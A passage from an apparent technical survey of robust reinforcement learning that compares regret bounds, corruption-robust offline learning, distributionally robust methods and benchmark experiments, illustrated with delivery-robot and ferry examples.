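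The constants are also large. For the algorithm that knows C^P, the full corruption term is C^P × H|S|⁴|A|, where |S| counts the states at all steps together. With ten states, two actions and five steps, one cancelled sailing adds 200,000 to the bound. The loss per episode is at most 5, so the bound is uninformative for the first 40,000 episodes.

When C^P is unknown, Jin and colleagues use model selection, in which an algorithm chooses among copies of the learner. Each copy gets feedback only when it is selected, and the selection probabilities keep changing. To handle this, they split each copy into several instances, one for each range of selection probabilities (between a half and one, between a quarter and a half, and so on). Each instance discards some of its feedback so that it always learns from a fixed share of its episodes, which also fixes the share of the corruption it has to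 allow for.

### A few adversarial steps in every episode

Schlisselberg and colleagues (2026) limit when the adversary can change transitions, but not how much. Transitions are adversarial at Λ fixed steps of each episode and follow fixed but unknown probabilities at all other steps. Losses may change at any step. The learner competes with the best fixed policy in hindsight and, at least in the basic version, knows which steps are adversarial.

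That policy may need to remember earlier states from the same episode. Wang, Ji and colleagues give an example of five episodes that alternate between two kernels. An early state in each episode shows which kernel applies, and the right action later depends on the kernel. The best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy that remembers the earlier state has zero loss. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore prove separate bounds for competing with history-dependent policies and with Markov policies, which use only the current state and step.

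The standard methods for adversarial losses need a fixed policy's visit probabilities to stay the same, so they fail if even one step is adversarial. Suppose an adversary chooses each day whether a ferry lands at the market or at the docks. The probability that a fixed policy later reaches a certain street then changes from day to day, but the probability of reaching it after landing at the docks stays the same.

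The algorithm uses this by splitting each visit probability into two parts:

visit probability = Σ over outcomes c of [ μ(s, a, c) × ϱ_t(c) ].

Here c records what happened at the adversarial steps so far, μ is the stable part, and ϱ_t(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions in episode t allow that outcome. The learner optimises μ, using ϱ_t(c) times the loss as the loss for that episode. It can estimate this product from what it observes.

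The cost is that the learner has to keep separate accounts for every outcome of the adversarial steps. The main terms of the regret bounds are:

- HS^Λ √(TSA^(Λ+1)) against history-dependent policies, for adversarial steps in any positions
- H√(TS^(Λ+2)A^(Λ+1)) against history-dependent policies, if the adversarial steps are consecutive
- H√(TS³A^(Λ+1)) against Markov policies, if the adversarial steps are consecutive.

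The bound given here for the second case comes from the paper's theorem, and it agrees with the general bound when Λ is 1, as it should. The paper's abstract gives a bound that is smaller by a factor of √S.

In the third case, the learner picks a complete plan for the adversarial block on entering it. One episode then provides information about every plan that would have taken the same actions, which removes the exponential dependence on S. However, this algorithm is computationally inefficient, whereas the other runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and T.

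If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, Schlisselberg and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps. With 20 steps, this takes 190 copies for Λ = 2 and 1,140 for Λ = 3. A bandit algorithm chooses which copy plays, and it has to keep trying all of them because each learns only from its own episodes. The regret then grows like T^(2/3), so halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows like √T. They doubt that the T^(2/3) rate is the best possible.

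The table shows how many episodes it takes for the main term of each bound to drop below HT, the largest possible loss. The calculations use ten states, four actions and 20 steps.

| Adversarial steps | Comparator | Λ = 1 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, any positions | History-dependent | 16,000 | 6.4 million | 2.6 billion |
| Known, consecutive | History-dependent | 16,000 | 640,000 | 26 million |
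| Known, consecutive | Markov | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |
| Unknown positions | History-dependent | 320,000 | 2.6 billion | 2 × 10¹³ |

Other terms in the bounds for known steps don't depend on Λ and require about 160,000 episodes on their own, so the smallest entries are too low. Even so, one or two adversarial steps are manageable in a simulator or a busy network. If all 20 steps were adversarial, the factor (SA)ᴴ in the bound of Wang, Ji and colleagues would be about 10³².

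### One unreliable component

These models fit better than either pure theory when the disturbance is frequent but confined to a few places. Schlisselberg and colleagues' examples are a vulnerable router in a communication network and a robot that meets a few obstacles. The table compares the three main models for such cases.

| | Lim and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Schlisselberg and colleagues |
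|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary may change | Some state-action pairs, within given sets | Any transition, up to a total; all losses | All transitions at Λ steps; all losses |
| Designer must specify | A set, or a list of nested sets, for each pair | Nothing, at the cost of a slightly larger bound | The adversarial steps, or at least their number |
| Comparator | Minimax policy | Best policy in hindsight | Best policy in hindsight |
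| Ferry that sails nine days in ten | At least 0.6 per delivery in the long run | No useful guarantee | Approaches 0.9 per delivery |

For the ferry, the choice depends partly on how much data the robot will collect. Competing with the best policy in hindsight can earn up to 0.3 more per delivery, but only after enough episodes. If the operator may react to the robot, the guarantee of 0.6 is safer. OLRM can also earn 0.9 while the ferry meets expectations, but it never removes a flag, so if a long run of cancellations makes the ferry fail the test, the robot stays on the road even after the service recovers.

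A single unreliable component can make one step adversarial or many. If the robot always reaches the ferry at step 5, then Λ is 1. If it can arrive at any of 20 steps, depending on its route, all 20 count as adversarial and the model of Schlisselberg and colleagues loses its advantage. In Lim and colleagues' model, the ferry is a single state-action pair no matter when the robot reaches it. A designer should therefore check whether the unreliable part always comes at the same step or only has a fixed place in the system.

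The designer needs only an upper bound on Λ, the number of adversarial steps, because a steady step is a special case of an adversarial one. But each extra step counted as adversarial increases the regret bound. With ten states and four actions, one extra step in an arbitrary position multiplies the number of episodes in the first row of the table by 400. Underestimating Λ is worse because the guarantee then no longer applies, as also happens when an uncertainty set leaves out something the adversary can do.

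Better monitoring may help more than a better algorithm. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that regret depends exponentially on the horizon only because the learner observes only its own path. If it could also see all the losses and where every action would have led after each episode, its regret would be of order √(H³ST log A), even with adversarial transitions at every step. With the numbers above, that bound becomes informative after about 280 episodes. In the ferry example, a daily record of sailings would show where taking the ferry would have led, even on days when the robot took the road. Finding a good policy can still take an impractical amount of computation if many steps are adversarial.

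Some components are unreliable only because nobody knows which of a few modes they are in. For example, a ferry company might run either a summer or a winter timetable all year. *Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (2024) models this case with a list of possible transition kernels, one of which is true. The learner keeps a robust guarantee while it identifies the true kernel, and it aims for the best reward under that kernel rather than the minimax value. The designer has to be confident that the list is complete and that the component won't switch kernels.

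## Handling corrupted data and a changed environment together

Suppose a forger has altered part of the delivery log, and roadworks will also begin once the robot has chosen a route. The robot needs a policy that does well in the worst environment near the nominal MDP, but its data give a false picture of the nominal MDP itself. If π̂ is the policy it learns, a suitable measure of failure is the robust shortfall

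V*_U − V_U(π̂),

where U is the uncertainty set around the true nominal MDP, not around the estimate. Without deployment shift, U contains only the nominal MDP, and the shortfall is the ordinary loss from learning on corrupted data.

### Contaminated data without deployment shift

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines ε-contamination of a fixed dataset. An uncorrupted process first produces N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. An adversary reads them all and replaces up to εN with arbitrary records. The learner sees only the resulting dataset. Its loss is the gap between the best policy's value and its own policy's value in the clean environment.

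More data can't close this gap entirely. With S states and A actions, some state-action pair makes up at most a share 1/(SA) of the records, and an adversary that concentrates all its forgeries there can falsify a share SAε of that pair's records. In the delivery log, the 150 relabelled trips are 7.5 per cent of all 2,000, but they are all on the short route, where they make up 15 per cent. Suppose the other route were worth 0.625. If the log's 550 successes on the short route are honest, the other route is better by 0.075. If the forger reduced them from 700, the short route is better by 0.075. Whichever route the robot picks, it loses 0.075 per delivery in one of the two cases, and more trips with the same share of forgeries would not help.

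Over H steps with rewards of at most 1, the unavoidable loss is of order SAHε. With 40 state-action pairs, ten steps and 1 per cent contamination, the argument gives a loss of about 2 out of a possible 10. The result holds even if the learner decides how often the dataset covers each pair, and even if the adversary alters only rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that works backwards from the last step and fits each step's values by robust regression, which tolerates a share of false points. If the dataset covers every state-action pair, the bound on the loss has one term that shrinks like 1/√N and another, of order H³ε/ξ, that more data doesn't reduce. In a table, ξ is the share of records on the least-covered pair. With 40 equally covered pairs and ten steps, the second term is below the largest possible loss only if fewer than one record in 4,000 is false, ignoring constants.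 This term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H², so it may greatly overstate the damage over long horizons.

If the dataset has gaps, the method subtracts a pessimism bonus, and the permanent part of the error grows like √ε instead of ε. The learner also has to know ε or a close upper bound on it. Suppose 1 per cent of the trips in a log went through a tunnel and all arrived on time, while half the trips by the other route did. If the log is uncorrupted, the tunnel is better by 0.5. But if someone forged that 1 per cent, the tunnel may never work, which would make the other route better by 0.5. A learner that finds the best policy from every uncorrupted log has to choose the tunnel, so it can't also be safe against 1 per cent contamination.

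Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from a stream of experience, has a similar permanent error. For corrupted rewards, Maity and Mitra prove an error floor of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the uncorrupted rewards. If one uncorrupted reward in 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, the rare rewards add 0.1 to the average, and σ is about 1. A learner that must tolerate 1 per cent corruption can't distinguish these rare rewards from corrupted ones. If the uncorrupted rewards never vary, the median recovers them exactly and the error disappears.

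*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) covers false next states as well as corrupted rewards. Its algorithm collects a batch of samples, limits the influence of extreme rewards, and updates its values once per batch. When rewards and σ are of order 1, the permanent error is the larger of two terms, σ√ε/(1 − γ) for rewards and ε/(1 − γ)² for next states. With 1 per cent corruption and γ = 0.9, both terms are 1, and the largest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the terms are 10 and 100, and the largest possible return is 100. The next-state term grows faster because a false next state substitutes the value of one entire future for another, and each update carries the error back to earlier states. The experiments used γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, so they hardly tested this compounding.

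In this model, samples are corrupted at random, and the adversary chooses only their contents. The adversary can't concentrate the corruption on a rarely visited state-action pair, so the permanent error does not depend on coverage. If someone edits a finished log, they can choose which records to corrupt, and the relevant bound is the one from Zhang and colleagues.

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) comes closer to handling both threats. In performative reinforcement learning, the environment reacts to the policy, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. The learner repeatedly deploys a policy, collects data and retrains, but a fraction ε of the data is corrupted. The learner aims for a stable policy, one that is best in the environment it creates. The paper's algorithm ends up within a distance of order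 √ε from such a policy, measured by how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

That result assumes that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the environment, and that the learner gets new data after every change. A delivery company whose own vans slow down the short route could use the result, but it would not help with roadworks that begin after the last retraining.

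### Correcting before hedging

In the forged log, the short route's estimate is 0.55 instead of 0.70, and the long route's is a correct 0.60. If the transition probabilities may also shift by up to 0.1 in total variation on either route after deployment, the true robust values are 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for the short route and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the long one.

| Method | Short route | Long route | Choice | True robust value of the choice |
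|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge around the forged estimate, radius 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | Long | 0.54 |
| Correct the estimate to 0.70, then hedge, radius 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Short | 0.60 |
| One ball for both errors, radius 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Long | 0.54 |

An uncertainty set built around the forged estimate protects the robot against roadworks in a model of the city where the short route is already bad. The set has the correct radius for changes at deployment but is centred on the wrong model.

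The third method puts a ball of radius 0.25 around the forged estimate. This ball contains every environment the robot might face, because the forgery moved the estimate of the short route's distribution by 0.15 and the roadworks may move the distribution itself by another 0.10. The method is double pessimism with forgery in place of sampling error. It certifies 0.45 for the long route, which is a true lower bound, but it loses 0.06 of robust value by rejecting the short route.

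The wide ball is still a sensible fallback when the designer can't correct the log. The 550 recorded successes could also include 150 forged ones, in which case the short route's robust value would be 0.30 and choosing the long route would avoid a loss of 0.24. The estimate of 0.70 has to come from information outside the log.

A small audit could supply it. Suppose customers' receipts show whether a trip actually failed, and the designer checks a random 100 of the short route's 450 recorded failures. About 33 turn out to be false, which implies about 150 false failures in all. If the receipts confirm the other records, the corrected success rate is 0.70, give or take 0.04. The ball's radius can then shrink from 0.25 to 0.14. This makes the short route's worst case 0.56, which is better than the long route's 0.54, so the designer can choose the short route.

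A filter can also delete honest records. Suppose a landslide blocked the long route on 5 of 1,000 honest trips, and a filter deletes the most extreme 1 per cent of records. If the filtered log contains no landslides, a chi-squared set around it excludes them too. With the radius of 0.048 used earlier, the set around the unfiltered log would have allowed for landslides on about 2 per cent of trips. Blanchet and colleagues, in their work on outlier rectification, criticise the usual practice of removing outliers first and estimating afterwards, because the outliers are removed without regard to what the estimate is for. Their own method chooses the repair and the estimate together, but it does not protect against later change. A designer who combines filtering with a robust set needs a filter that can distinguish false records from rare honest ones.

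### How hedging amplifies outliers

A worst-case calculation gives more weight to bad outcomes, and false records are often among the worst. Blanchet and colleagues describe the adversary in a divergence-based set, such as a KL or chi-squared set, as reweighting the samples within a budget. For total variation, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, state the effect as a formula. With radius ρ, the worst-case expected loss is

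(1 − ρ) × (average of the largest 1 − ρ fraction of losses) + ρ × (largest possible loss).

In the earlier log of nine 10-minute deliveries and one mistyped as 1,000 minutes, the plain average is 109 minutes. If an uncertainty set of radius 0.1 allows weight to move only among recorded times, the worst case shifts the weight of one ordinary delivery to the error, raising the average to 208 minutes. If the designer corrects the error first, the worst-case average is 10 minutes.

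Chi-squared sets can amplify a rare false record much more. Suppose all 1,000 trips by the long route arrived late, and a forger changes one to a failure. At a radius of 0.048, the set around the honest log allows no failures, while the set around the forged log allows a failure rate of up to 0.8 per cent, eight times the share of records forged. At a radius of 1, the forged log's set allows up to 3.3 per cent.

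Hedging amplifies forged records only when their rewards are low. When a forger makes a bad route look good by creating records with high rewards, hedging reduces their weight, but the reduction may be much too small. For example, hedging by 0.1 doesn't offset a forgery that raised the estimate by 0.25. Hedging therefore can't replace correction for either kind of forgery.

### A method for one-shot decisions

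In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) prove a guarantee that covers both threats for a single decision. The decision is a vector of weights w for predicting an outcome y from features x, such as delivery time from distance and parcel weight. An adversary has replaced a share ε of the records, and the features will shift after deployment.

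They measure the shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Writing P₀ for the clean distribution, the problem is

min over w of [ max over Q within distance ρ of P₀ of E_Q ℓ(w; x, y) ].

The set is centred on P₀, which the learner never sees directly. The method works as follows:

1. Replace the inner maximum by a penalty. For the losses they consider, the worst-case loss equals the average loss under P₀ plus ρζ‖w‖, where ζ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the prediction. If the predicted time rises by 3 minutes per kilometre and distances may shift by 2 kilometres on average, the penalty on the average absolute error is 6 minutes.
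2. Give each record a bounded multiplier that reflects how its loss changes with the prediction. The weights can then be improved using one average, that of the features times their multipliers.
3. Estimate this average with a robust method that limits the influence of false records.
4. Update w using the robust average and the penalty, then update each record's multiplier from the raw data. A false record may get a wrong multiplier, but it was already false, so the number of bad records doesn't grow.
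5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and return an average of the weights found along the way.

The two threats can be handled separately because the penalty depends on w and ρ but not on any record. Hedging therefore can't amplify false records, and correction only has to recover an average under the clean distribution.

The worst-case loss of the result exceeds the best possible by at most order σζ√ε‖w*‖, where w* is the best weight vector and σ² bounds the variance of the features in every direction. This bound does not depend on ρ or directly on the number of features d, but it doesn't vanish with more data. Achieving it requires on the order of d/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors.

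The assumptions are restrictive. The loss must be convex, depend on the features only through a linear prediction, and grow at most linearly. This covers absolute-error regression and logistic regression but not ordinary squared error. The main result lets the features shift but not the outcomes. The algorithm also needs ε, σ and the distance from its starting point to w* as inputs.

Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method of this kind. It should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no deployment shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation when there is no contamination. A single Wasserstein ball enlarged to cover outliers fails the first check because, as ρ goes to zero, it averages only the records with the largest losses, which Li and colleagues call the opposite of robust estimation. DORO, an earlier method they discuss, looks for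 the subset of the data with the lowest worst-case loss. Its theory covers the exact solution, but there is no proof that its algorithm gets close to that solution.

### From one decision to many

No published theorem appears to do the same for robust MDPs, by learning a policy from contaminated samples and bounding its robust shortfall under a general uncertainty set. The usual offline theory assumes uncorrupted data. For example, *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes historical data drawn from the nominal environment. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) improve the centre of the uncertainty set by combining a few samples from the target environment with side information about how it differs from the source. Their guarantee covers environment shift and scarce samples, but not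 corrupted records.

For total variation sets, a crude guarantee follows from the argument behind the simulation lemma. Suppose the rewards are known and at most a share η of the next states recorded for any state-action pair is false. With enough data, each estimated next-state distribution is then within about η of the true one. Moving the centre of a total variation set by η changes the worst-case average by at most η times the range of next-state values. If an episode is worth at most 1, a policy's robust value therefore changes by at most η(H − 1)/2 over H steps, and planning with the wrong centre costs at most twice that:

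robust shortfall ≤ η(H − 1).

For η = 0.01 and ten steps, this is 0.09, whatever the deployment radius. So hedging around an uncorrected estimate is acceptable when every pair's records are nearly clean. But an adversary who can choose which records to falsify can make η as large as ε divided by the least-covered pair's share of the data. With 40 equally covered pairs and ten steps, the bound guarantees nothing once one record in 360 is false. The derivation also fails for chi-squared and KL sets, where a small change in the centre can change the worst case much more.

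Deployment shift makes the coverage problem worse, because a robust policy depends on states that the log rarely contains. The robot in the earlier example has to choose between two manoeuvres to get out of a ditch, one of which works with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. Suppose it enters the ditch in one of every 1,000 three-step episodes. A log of 100,000 episodes has 300,000 records, about 100 of which show an attempt to get out. A forger who swaps the names of the manoeuvres in those records alters 0.03 per cent of the log. In the nominal MDP, choosing the wrong manoeuvre lowers the value by only 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 per episode, so the forgery is almost harmless by the standard of a guarantee for corrupted data alone. If the environment may also shift by 0.1 in total variation, the loss in robust value is about 0.06, a hundred times as much.

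Li and colleagues avoid both difficulties because they make one prediction from data whose distribution doesn't depend on the decision. In an MDP, the target for each step includes the estimated value of the next state, which other false records may have distorted. The worst-case transitions also depend on those estimates, so someone who falsifies records to change which state looks worst also changes what the policy guards against. Protection against the worst case usually can't be written as a penalty separate from the data.

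Contamination sets are an exception when rewards do not depend on the next state, because planning for the worst case in a set of weight R only lowers the discount factor to γ(1 − R). A designer could therefore run Maity and Mitra's batch algorithm with that smaller factor and get a robust policy from corrupted rewards and next states. If the estimated action values are within e of the true values, a short calculation shows that the policy's worst-case return is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best achievable.

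With γ = 0.95, R = 0.1, uncorrupted and noise-free rewards, and one false next state in 1,000, e is about 0.05, ignoring constants. The shortfall is then at most 1.9, when the largest possible return is 20. Without the hedge, e would be 0.4 and the bound on the ordinary loss would be 16. Hedging helps here because it shortens the effective horizon, which leaves less time for errors to compound.

The drawback is that a contamination set, however large, never makes the robot with one parcel give up the short route.

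## Testing an agent for each kind of robustness

Few of the bounds so far cover deployed neural networks, so most claims about a particular agent rest on experiments. The experiment's design determines which threat the result concerns.

### Two tests and a combined one

An experimenter can test robustness to deployment shift by training the agent on clean data, freezing its policy and scoring it in altered environments. To test robustness to data corruption, the experimenter alters the training data and scores the resulting policy in the clean environment. A combined test alters both the training data and the environment used for scoring.

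An example with three delivery robots shows why neither test can replace the other. Each robot learns from a log of 100 trips on each route, in which an attacker may have relabelled 11 of the short route's 70 successes as failures. After training, roadworks may lower the short route's true success rate from 0.70 to 0.40.

- The plain robot takes the route with the higher average in the log.
- The hedging robot takes the route with the better worst case for a total variation radius of 0.3.
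- The correcting robot knows that 11 of the short route's recorded failures may be false, and counts them as successes.

| Log | Roads when scored | Plain | Hedging | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Honest | Roadworks | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Forged | Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Forged | Roadworks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The hedging robot does better on the deployment shift test (second row), and the correcting robot does better on the corruption test (third row). An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would recommend the wrong robot for the other threat.

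In the last row, the plain robot does as well as the hedging one only because the forger happened to steer it away from the road that later got worse. A combined test therefore needs the other three rows as controls.

The hedging robot's score also never changes, so it looks perfectly robust to forgery when measured by the drop from its clean score. However, it loses 0.1 on every delivery when the roads are unchanged. Experimenters should report the scores as well as the drops.

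### What to vary and what to compare

Tests should vary the disturbance from zero to well past the level the method assumes, because only testing can show how fast performance falls once the guarantee no longer applies. A corruption test should vary the share of false records, which fields are false, and whether the errors are random or chosen to do harm.

The radius the method assumes should vary too. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained agents for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with several fixed radii. Agents trained with small radii performed poorly under perturbation, while those trained with large radii were so cautious that they earned less reward than they could have. Their proposed method gradually enlarges the radius during training. Under perturbation, it earned on average 24.1 per cent more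 reward than the alternatives they tried.

Three baselines are especially informative. The first is the same algorithm without its robust component, given equal training and tuning. The second is a simple policy that ignores whatever the adversary attacks, such as always taking the long route. The third is a method designed for the other threat, which shows whether the test distinguishes between the two kinds of robustness.

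Some results point to a faulty design:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| All agents score the same at every level of disturbance | The disturbance is too weak or never reaches the agent |
| Altered rewards don't change a frozen policy's behaviour | The policy has stopped learning, so the alteration has to happen during training |
| A baseline fails even without a disturbance | The comparison measures how well training went, not robustness |
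| An agent trained on forged rewards gets a high score, also in forged rewards | The experimenter scored it in the corrupted environment |
| The robust agent leads only at a radius chosen on the test conditions | The test conditions influenced the tuning |

### What a current benchmark covers

Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib benchmark (October 2026) mostly tests for deployment shift. By default, they train each agent on the nominal task, freeze the policy and then change the environment. They use five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition. For three simulated walking robots, they multiply gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the most severe. Scores run roughly from 0 for a poor reference policy to 100 for a good one. Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points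 higher at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the shifts grew.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. One family of offline methods, which trains on futures generated by a learned model, scored 9.8 points above the average of six standard algorithms but only 2.5 above its own base algorithm (95 per cent interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of the apparent gain therefore came from a strong base algorithm. Online methods gained more over their base algorithms, about 6 points, but longer training may explain part of this. Two of them, which train against an adversary that falsifies observations, had about 5 million steps of experience, while their base algorithm had 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the method was originally trained that way.

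Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, so an agent trained this way also needs testing outside the range used in training. In the walking tasks, the parameters varied by up to 10 per cent during training. The mildest test level lies within that range, so only the other levels, which lie outside it, test whether the agent can cope with conditions it has never met.

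Testing one shift at a time also overstates robustness. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their nominal scores when several shifts acted together. Measuring only return can also miss constraint violations. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods each succeeded about 99.6 per cent of the time under shift, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

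RobustRLlib largely leaves out data corruption. Chen and colleagues add noise or delays to rewards during training and then score the agent in the nominal environment, as a corruption test should. But the noise is random rather than chosen by an adversary with a corruption budget, and none of the 17 robust methods is designed for corrupted data. The benchmark therefore can't support claims about robustness to poisoned logs.

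The benchmark also doesn't directly test the guarantees of robust MDPs. It averages over chosen conditions, whereas those guarantees concern the worst environment in a set. The conditions also don't fit the usual sets. In a simulator without randomness, each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Changing gravity by 1 per cent shifts that next state slightly, so the old and new distributions have no outcome in common. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. RFQI, the library's closest counterpart to robust value iteration, uses total variation radii of 0.3 to 0.5, which wouldn't cover even this small change. A Wasserstein set would, because it measures how far the next state has moved. RFQI's scores are therefore evidence of how the method performs, but they don't test its theorem.

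### A distributionally robust deep learner

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the robust Bellman equation to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network together and rewards the policy for randomness. The method learns from a fixed dataset and guards against transitions within KL divergence δ of the nominal transitions. RobustRLlib uses the name DR-SAC for a different method, SAC with domain randomisation.

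Searching over all distributions in the set is impossible when states are continuous. Instead, they use a known identity that reduces the search to a single number β for each state and action:

worst-case value = max over β ≥ 0 of [ −β ln E(e^(−V/β)) − βδ ],

where E is the average over nominal next states. For the delivery robot's short route, with δ = 0.023, the best β is about 2.26. The formula then gives 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, the same worst case as before. β is also the rate at which this one-step worst case falls as the radius grows, and Satheesh and colleagues use it to decide how fast to enlarge the radius.

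Two approximations make the method practical. First, a neural network learns β for all states and actions together, which cut training time on the simplest task from 260 minutes to 4.7. Second, a generative model trained on the dataset supplies extra next states. Estimating the average inside the logarithm requires several next states for the same state and action, but a dataset with continuous states almost never contains more than one.

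Cui and colleagues trained agents on a million records per task from the nominal environment, then changed physical parameters, added noise to observations or replaced some actions with random ones. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, DR-SAC had an average reward of 240 after a 20 per cent change in engine power, while every other method fell below 180. With 30 per cent less power, DR-SAC's reward was 9.8 times SAC's, the largest ratio they report, but the ratio is large partly because SAC's reward was close to zero. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50 per cent, while SAC fell below 5,950, a gap of about 6 per cent.

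The comparison with RFQI is weaker evidence than the comparison with SAC. RFQI did badly in two of the five tasks even without a disturbance, possibly because it stays close to the logged actions and many of those were random. In LunarLander, RFQI scored 201 without a disturbance and DR-SAC scored 240, so much of the gap between them under disturbance already existed without one.

The choice of radius also favoured DR-SAC. Cui and colleagues tried several radii in each task, kept the one that made DR-SAC most robust, and used the same number for RFQI. But RFQI measures its radius in total variation, while DR-SAC uses KL divergence. In the cart-and-pole task, the radius was 0.75. A KL radius of that size allows a total variation change of at most 0.61, so RFQI had to guard against larger changes than DR-SAC did.

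The theory inspired DR-SAC but doesn't cover the agents in the experiments. The convergence proof assumes finitely many actions and exact calculations, whereas the experiments use continuous actions, neural networks and an estimated transition model. The pendulum task has deterministic physics, so changing the pendulum's length takes the environment outside a KL set of any radius around the true nominal transitions. Adding observation noise doesn't change the transitions. DR-SAC's uncertainty set therefore doesn't explain its gains in these tests.

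### Corrupting the dataset instead

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used the opposite design in an earlier study, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They altered 30 per cent of the records in logs from three simulated walking robots, then scored the trained agents in the clean environment, with four training runs each. They attacked states, actions, rewards and next states separately. Random attacks added noise of one standard deviation. Adversarial attacks used trained value estimates to choose harmful changes, or reversed the sign of the reward.

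| Method | Random: score | Random: drop | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Behaviour cloning copies the logged actions and ignores reward. Like the hedging robot, it had the smallest drop but a low score. EDAC is pessimistic about actions that are rare in the log, but it lost more than two thirds of its clean score, so this kind of pessimism evidently doesn't protect against corrupted data.

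Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also copies logged actions, but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. Yang and colleagues' Robust IQL modifies IQL by rescaling the observations, taking a low quantile of several estimates as each action's value, and using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones. False next states create extreme targets for the value estimates, and the Huber loss limits the influence of these targets. With random false next states in Hopper, IQL scored 1.3 and Robust IQL scored 51.5.

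The quantile replaces IQL's rule of taking the lower of two value estimates. That rule helped against most attacks, but with extreme targets it kept lowering the values until they diverged. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on which field of the record is corrupted.

The paper's main theorem covers IQL, not Robust IQL, and assumes that the learner already has the exact optimal value function. It bounds the loss from corruption by imitation errors plus

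2R/(1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N),

where R is the largest reward, M ≥ 1 measures coverage, ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front is 20,000, while no policy can earn more than 100. Changing 30 per cent of the rewards by only 0.0001 each already makes the bound exceed 100, so it guarantees nothing for the experiments. A separate result for the Huber loss assumes that the errors in the targets average to zero, which a forger has no reason to arrange.

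Later work builds on the same ideas. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yang, Wang, Wu and Li that gives corrupted samples less weight, though they don't include it in their library. A study that tests for shifts both during and after training also uses the Huber loss.

### Shifts in training and after it

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner with a little data from the target robot and plenty from a source robot that moves differently. The source might be an inaccurate simulator, and the target robot may wear out after deployment.

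IGDF, an existing method for combining source and target data, scored 40.9 per cent lower on Hopper when the joints' range of motion was changed after training at a medium level, and 72.4 per cent lower at a hard level. With only a tenth of the target data, its score fell further at every level. A test of deployment shift should therefore also vary the amount of clean target data.

DROCO uses the ordinary Bellman update for target records. For source records, it takes the worst value among several next states predicted by an ensemble of models trained on the target data. This calculation both discounts source records that may mislead and prepares the agent for later change.

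In the clean target environment, DROCO's total score over 16 datasets was 1,105, compared with 970 for OTDF, the next best method. Qiao and colleagues then changed the environment without retraining the agents. The table shows results for one HalfCheetah dataset. The scores after each change are calculated from the paper's reported percentage drops.

| Condition | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
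| Clean target environment | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Mild change in joint range | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
| Mild change in body shape | 39 | 30 | 10 |
| Strongest adversarial change | 42 | 21 | 8 |

OTDF is the better choice if nothing changes after deployment, and DROCO is better under every change shown. But both baselines address only the difference between source and target. Without a distributionally robust baseline, the experiment can't show whether DROCO handles changes after deployment better than existing methods built for that purpose.

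This doesn't test the combined threat of forged records and roadworks either, because the source data are accurate records of a different robot and the learner knows which records come from it. When records are forged, the learner has no such labels, and the forger can alter whichever records do the most damage.

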